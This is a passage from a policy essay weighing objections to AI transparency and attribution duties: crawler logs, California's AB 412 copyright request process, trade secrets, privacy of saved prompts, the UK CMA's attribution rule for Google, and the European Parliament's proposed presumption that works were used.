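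New York's AB 8595 would have made developers publish the web addresses their crawlers visited. Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* quotes an objection from Andrew Mayne, a novelist and AI consultant who has worked on an OpenAI model. He says that listing an address that led to a PDF of one of his novels wouldn't prove that the model had learned about the novel there, because it could have learned about it from hundreds of discussions, promotional material or the book's Amazon page.

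Mayne is right about contribution. The retraining experiments support an even stronger objection, because their models learned some facts from texts that never stated those facts. A log of web addresses also can't establish a match unless the developer has kept the text, because web pages change.

A copyright owner may also need the log to show that a developer had access to her work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of California's bill on copyrighted training data, explains that similarity alone doesn't prove copying in US law. Without direct evidence of copying, the owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work, either because it was widely distributed or because a chain of events brought it to the defendant. A bestselling novelist can easily show wide distribution. The illustrator's heron is on a small website, so she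 would need to show the chain of events, and a crawler log that includes her site's address could document part of it.

Reason Foundation opposes the bill but accepts that it might have helped publishers prove violations. The foundation's practical objection is stronger. Engineers rarely log every request their software makes, and a court might read the bill as covering every page employees open while checking a model's answers by hand. Legislators could avoid that by limiting the duty to pages collected for training.

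### Small developers and the copyright register

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed AB 412 since early 2025. In its first post on the bill, EFF called it an impossible standard that could be "a death sentence" for a small startup. Part of EFF's objection concerns the US Copyright Office's register of works, which it compares to a card catalogue. In a letter to legislators, EFF (2026) added that developers can't search the register automatically, that an owner may register a work after the developer has looked, and that one registration may cover a whole group of photographs with little information about each. In June of that year, EFF argued that large companies will hire lawyers and compliance teams to deal with this, but small ones usually can't.

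These are good reasons not to make developers identify every registered work in advance. Legislators amended the bill in June 2026, partly in response to technical concerns. In the final version on the California Legislature's record, the owner must first send proof of identity and a registration number, and the developer then has 30 days to look for that owner's works. The developer has to search only the datasets and records it keeps. A two-person company that fine-tuned an existing model on a billion tokens could store a searchable index of them in about 7 gigabytes. The bill also exempts models trained only on free public datasets or only on licensed works.

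Pictures would still be difficult. A registration number doesn't show the developer what the heron looks like, and the bill doesn't require the illustrator to send a copy good enough to train on. The developer could ask for other information it reasonably needs, which might include a thumbnail, but it would then have to find cropped and resized copies as well as exact ones. In 2025, EFF objected to an earlier duty to help owners create digital fingerprints of their works, because there were no established standards and small teams had no realistic way to do it. That concern still applies to pictures, but much less to text.

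The penalties could also be severe. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation with a penalty of at least $1,000, so a developer that ignored 50 owners for 100 days could owe $5 million. The June amendments softened this by requiring owners to give 30 days' warning before suing, and a developer that answered within that time would owe nothing.

EFF also doubts that copyright owners need the bill. It counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the US, and says courts have made assumptions against the companies when it was unclear which works they had used. Those cases show that some owners can afford to sue, but the illustrator may not be able to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee points out that a lawsuit is the only way to learn whether a developer used a particular work, and that many artists can't pay for one.

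AB 412 would have left that inequality in place, because an owner who got no answer would still have had to go to court. Brookings' *The problems with California’s pending AI copyright legislation* argues that the bill favours large rights owners for this reason. A Senate committee shelved the bill on 13 August 2026, less than three weeks before the session's deadline.

### Trade secrets

CCIA warns that even general descriptions of a model's design, data sources and crawlers may reveal sensitive information. The European Parliament, however, states in its March 2026 resolution that merely naming the third-party content a company used does not reveal a trade secret under EU law.

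A resolution can't settle that question. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A collection can be secret as a whole even when each item in it is public. The Parliament's view is therefore convincing for a single work but doubtful for a complete list. A competitor learns almost nothing from knowing that one developer has the illustrator's essays, but it could learn how to assemble a similar dataset from a list of every site and the amount taken from each. The Parliament itself allows for trade secrets when it asks companies to keep detailed records of their crawling.

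If anyone could ask about any work, the answers could be combined into such a list. AB 412 limited this risk by allowing requests only from owners about their own works, normally no more than once a quarter for each model.

The UK's rule lets Google withhold commercially harmful information from the public but not from the regulator. Under the CMA's notes, Google can't claim significant harm merely because publishers might opt out once they have the information, or because it has never disclosed such information before.

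### Logs and personal data

To protect privacy, some AI companies limit how long they keep users' prompts and the model's replies. CCIA argues that Japan's code may conflict with these policies. The conflict looks small, because the café owner supplies her own prompt and picture, and the company doesn't need either to look up an address.

The objection is much stronger for run-time inputs. The clinic can't show that a medication list led to the ibuprofen warning unless it saved the list or can reconstruct it. A log complete enough to explain the warning also contains the patient's medical details, which an intruder could steal. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A rule that made every chatbot save everything indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with that.

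The privacy risk depends partly on who keeps the log. A clinic already holds the patient's medical record, so saving the prompt adds fairly little risk. The operator of a general chatbot may hold conversations about divorce, debt and illness that are recorded nowhere else. It could let users download the full inputs behind an answer and then delete its own copy. If it kept a short code computed from the file, it could later check whether a user who complained had altered the file.

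Searching training data also creates privacy risks. If a developer let anyone search for any phrase, a stranger could look up a woman's name and find her old address. Checking searchers' identities reduces this risk, but the developer then collects identity documents from thousands of people. AB 412 would have restricted what developers could do with the information that owners sent them.

### Too many links

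Google told the CMA that having to credit every significant contributor could fill answers with poor sources. In its decision, the CMA accepted that people can reasonably disagree about the best way to show sources, and that prescribing a design could make the product worse. It still kept the duty to attribute because publishers need to be confident that Google will credit the content it uses.

Google has a good point about support. One NHS page is more useful than twelve links of mixed quality to someone checking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. But a short list may leave out pages that shaped the answer, so it is less useful to publishers who care about contribution.

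If an answer draws on twelve pages, Google could show readers links to three and still report the use of all twelve to their publishers. OpenAttribution asked the CMA to require similar reporting, with data on each time Google retrieves, cites or displays a page. It points out that Microsoft began showing publishers in February 2026 how often its Copilot assistant and Bing's AI summaries cite them. Such counts don't distinguish an answer's main source from a page it cites only to contradict. OpenAttribution also wants outsiders to be able to check the figures. It draws a comparison with online advertising, where platforms certified their own audience figures for years and gained advertisers' trust only when others could verify them.

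The table gives a judgement on each objection for the three kinds of link:

| Objection | Match | Contribution | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions are too small to trace | Weak; software can find copied text | Strong for single training documents, weak for run-time inputs | Irrelevant |
| An address doesn't show where a model learned something | Partly right; the developer also needs the saved text | Right | Irrelevant; the reader can check the page |
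| Small developers can't cope | Strong for searching the register, weaker for searching their own data | Strong for routine use, since estimates take a lot of computing | Weak; even small models can quote retrieved pages |
| Disclosure reveals trade secrets | Weak for one work, stronger for a full list | Moderate; scores could show which data are most valuable | Weak for public pages |
| Tracing exposes personal data | Moderate; searches can reveal other people's data | Strong where it needs saved prompts and records | Weak for public pages |
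| Too many sources make answers worse | Weak; most answers contain little copied text | Strong for what readers see, weak for reports to publishers | Strong against listing every page |

### Five ways to limit a duty

Legislators can allow for these problems in how they write a duty. The main options are:

| Wording | What it avoids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "To the extent technically feasible" | Demands that no current method can meet | Somebody has to judge whether an excuse is true |
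| Comply or explain | Fixed rules for very different companies | A poor explanation may have no consequences |
| Answers on request | Identifying billions of works in advance | It helps only people who already suspect something |
| Mandatory record-keeping | Lost evidence | Storage costs and risks to privacy |
| A presumption of use | Making owners prove what only the company knows | A company without records may be unable to defend itself |

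A feasibility clause needs a regulator capable of enforcing it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish technical feasibility, which requires accepted technical solutions, from institutional feasibility, which requires a government able to put the rule into practice. When they wrote, they found no US agency with the position and resources to audit AI systems. Without such an agency, a company could cite its real inability to measure a document's contribution as a reason not to run a simple text search.

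CCIA fears that "comply or explain" will become compulsory in practice, through Japan's public list of participating companies and pressure from regulators, business partners and possible litigants. If so, the code could be more effective than its voluntary status suggests. But no official reviews the explanations, so the pressure depends on customers and rights holders reading them and caring about what they say.

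Answering requests can also help developers. The Concept Art Association, one of AB 412's sponsors, argued that a developer could use the process to reassure an owner whose work was not in its data. CCIA, however, objects that companies rather than courts would have to assess claims first, and it expects people to use requests to gather evidence outside court procedures. The limits on who may ask and how often reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

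The accuracy of a developer's answer depends on the records it has kept. AB 412's final text would have required developers to keep the requests they received but not their training data. A developer could therefore have shortened its searches and made its answers more reassuring by deleting that data. Requiring developers to keep training records as well as answer requests would close that gap.

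### Presuming that a work was used

The European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption for cases where the company behind a generative AI model or system has not fully met its transparency duties. The court would presume that the company had used protected works for training or retrieval unless the company disproved it. If the owner of a work won the case, the company would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

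Suppose 1,000 owners each claim that a developer trained on one of their works, and 300 of them are right. Two developers face these claims, and neither has published the list that the Parliament wants. One kept its training data, while the other deleted them. If the only question is whether the developer used each work, the results might be:

| | Developer that kept its data | Developer that deleted its data |
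|---|---|---|
| Works it really used | 300 | 300 |
| Successful claims without the presumption | 300, if courts order a search | Perhaps 10, where the model reproduces long passages |
| Successful claims with the presumption | 300 | 1,000 |

The developer that kept its data can search it for each work and disprove the 700 mistaken claims, though it might miss some reworded copies. The other developer, with no data to search, could run membership tests on its model, but a negative result would prove little.

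Deleting the data lets a developer avoid 290 justified claims if there is no presumption, but exposes it to 700 unjustified claims if there is one. The presumption therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep records, which an ordinary disclosure rule may not. It gives them less reason to publish a list, because a developer with records loses the same 300 cases either way, although publishing might save it some legal costs.

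Companies would also have little reason to list works they might not have used, because listing a work comes close to admitting they used it.

### Who could lose unfairly

Some companies would lack records for innocent reasons. A developer might have deleted its data to protect the people described in it, or years before any law required keeping it. Another might have bought a dataset that came without web addresses. The clinic could be even worse placed. The Parliament wants transparency duties to cover organisations that use AI systems as well as developers, but a clinic that rents a model can't search the training data.

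The resolution would also apply the presumption unless a company had "fully complied" with its duties, so one missing entry in a list of a billion works might trigger it. Elsewhere the resolution says the presumption should apply "under certain conditions", which leaves room for a higher threshold.

The preamble to the resolution suggests a further presumption, that a company has crawled content whenever its AI system handles users' queries, even if the company has been transparent. A company that saves what its software retrieves could quickly show that a particular page wasn't used in an answer, but one that deletes each conversation to protect the user could not. The presumption would therefore penalise the second company for a policy that privacy regulators might welcome.

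Rights holders wouldn't benefit equally either. A large publisher could bring thousands of claims at once, whereas the illustrator would have to find a lawyer and wait for the outcome before recovering any costs. The presumption would establish only that the developer had used her heron drawing, not that the drawing had influenced a particular picture. The developer could still argue that the use was lawful, since EU law allows some copying for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out.

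A narrower presumption could reduce unfair losses. It might apply only to models trained after a record-keeping duty took effect, and only when an owner had some evidence of use, such as a server log showing a visit from the developer's crawler. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 owners have such evidence, including all 300 whose works the developer used. The developer without records would then lose 100 unjustified claims instead of 700.
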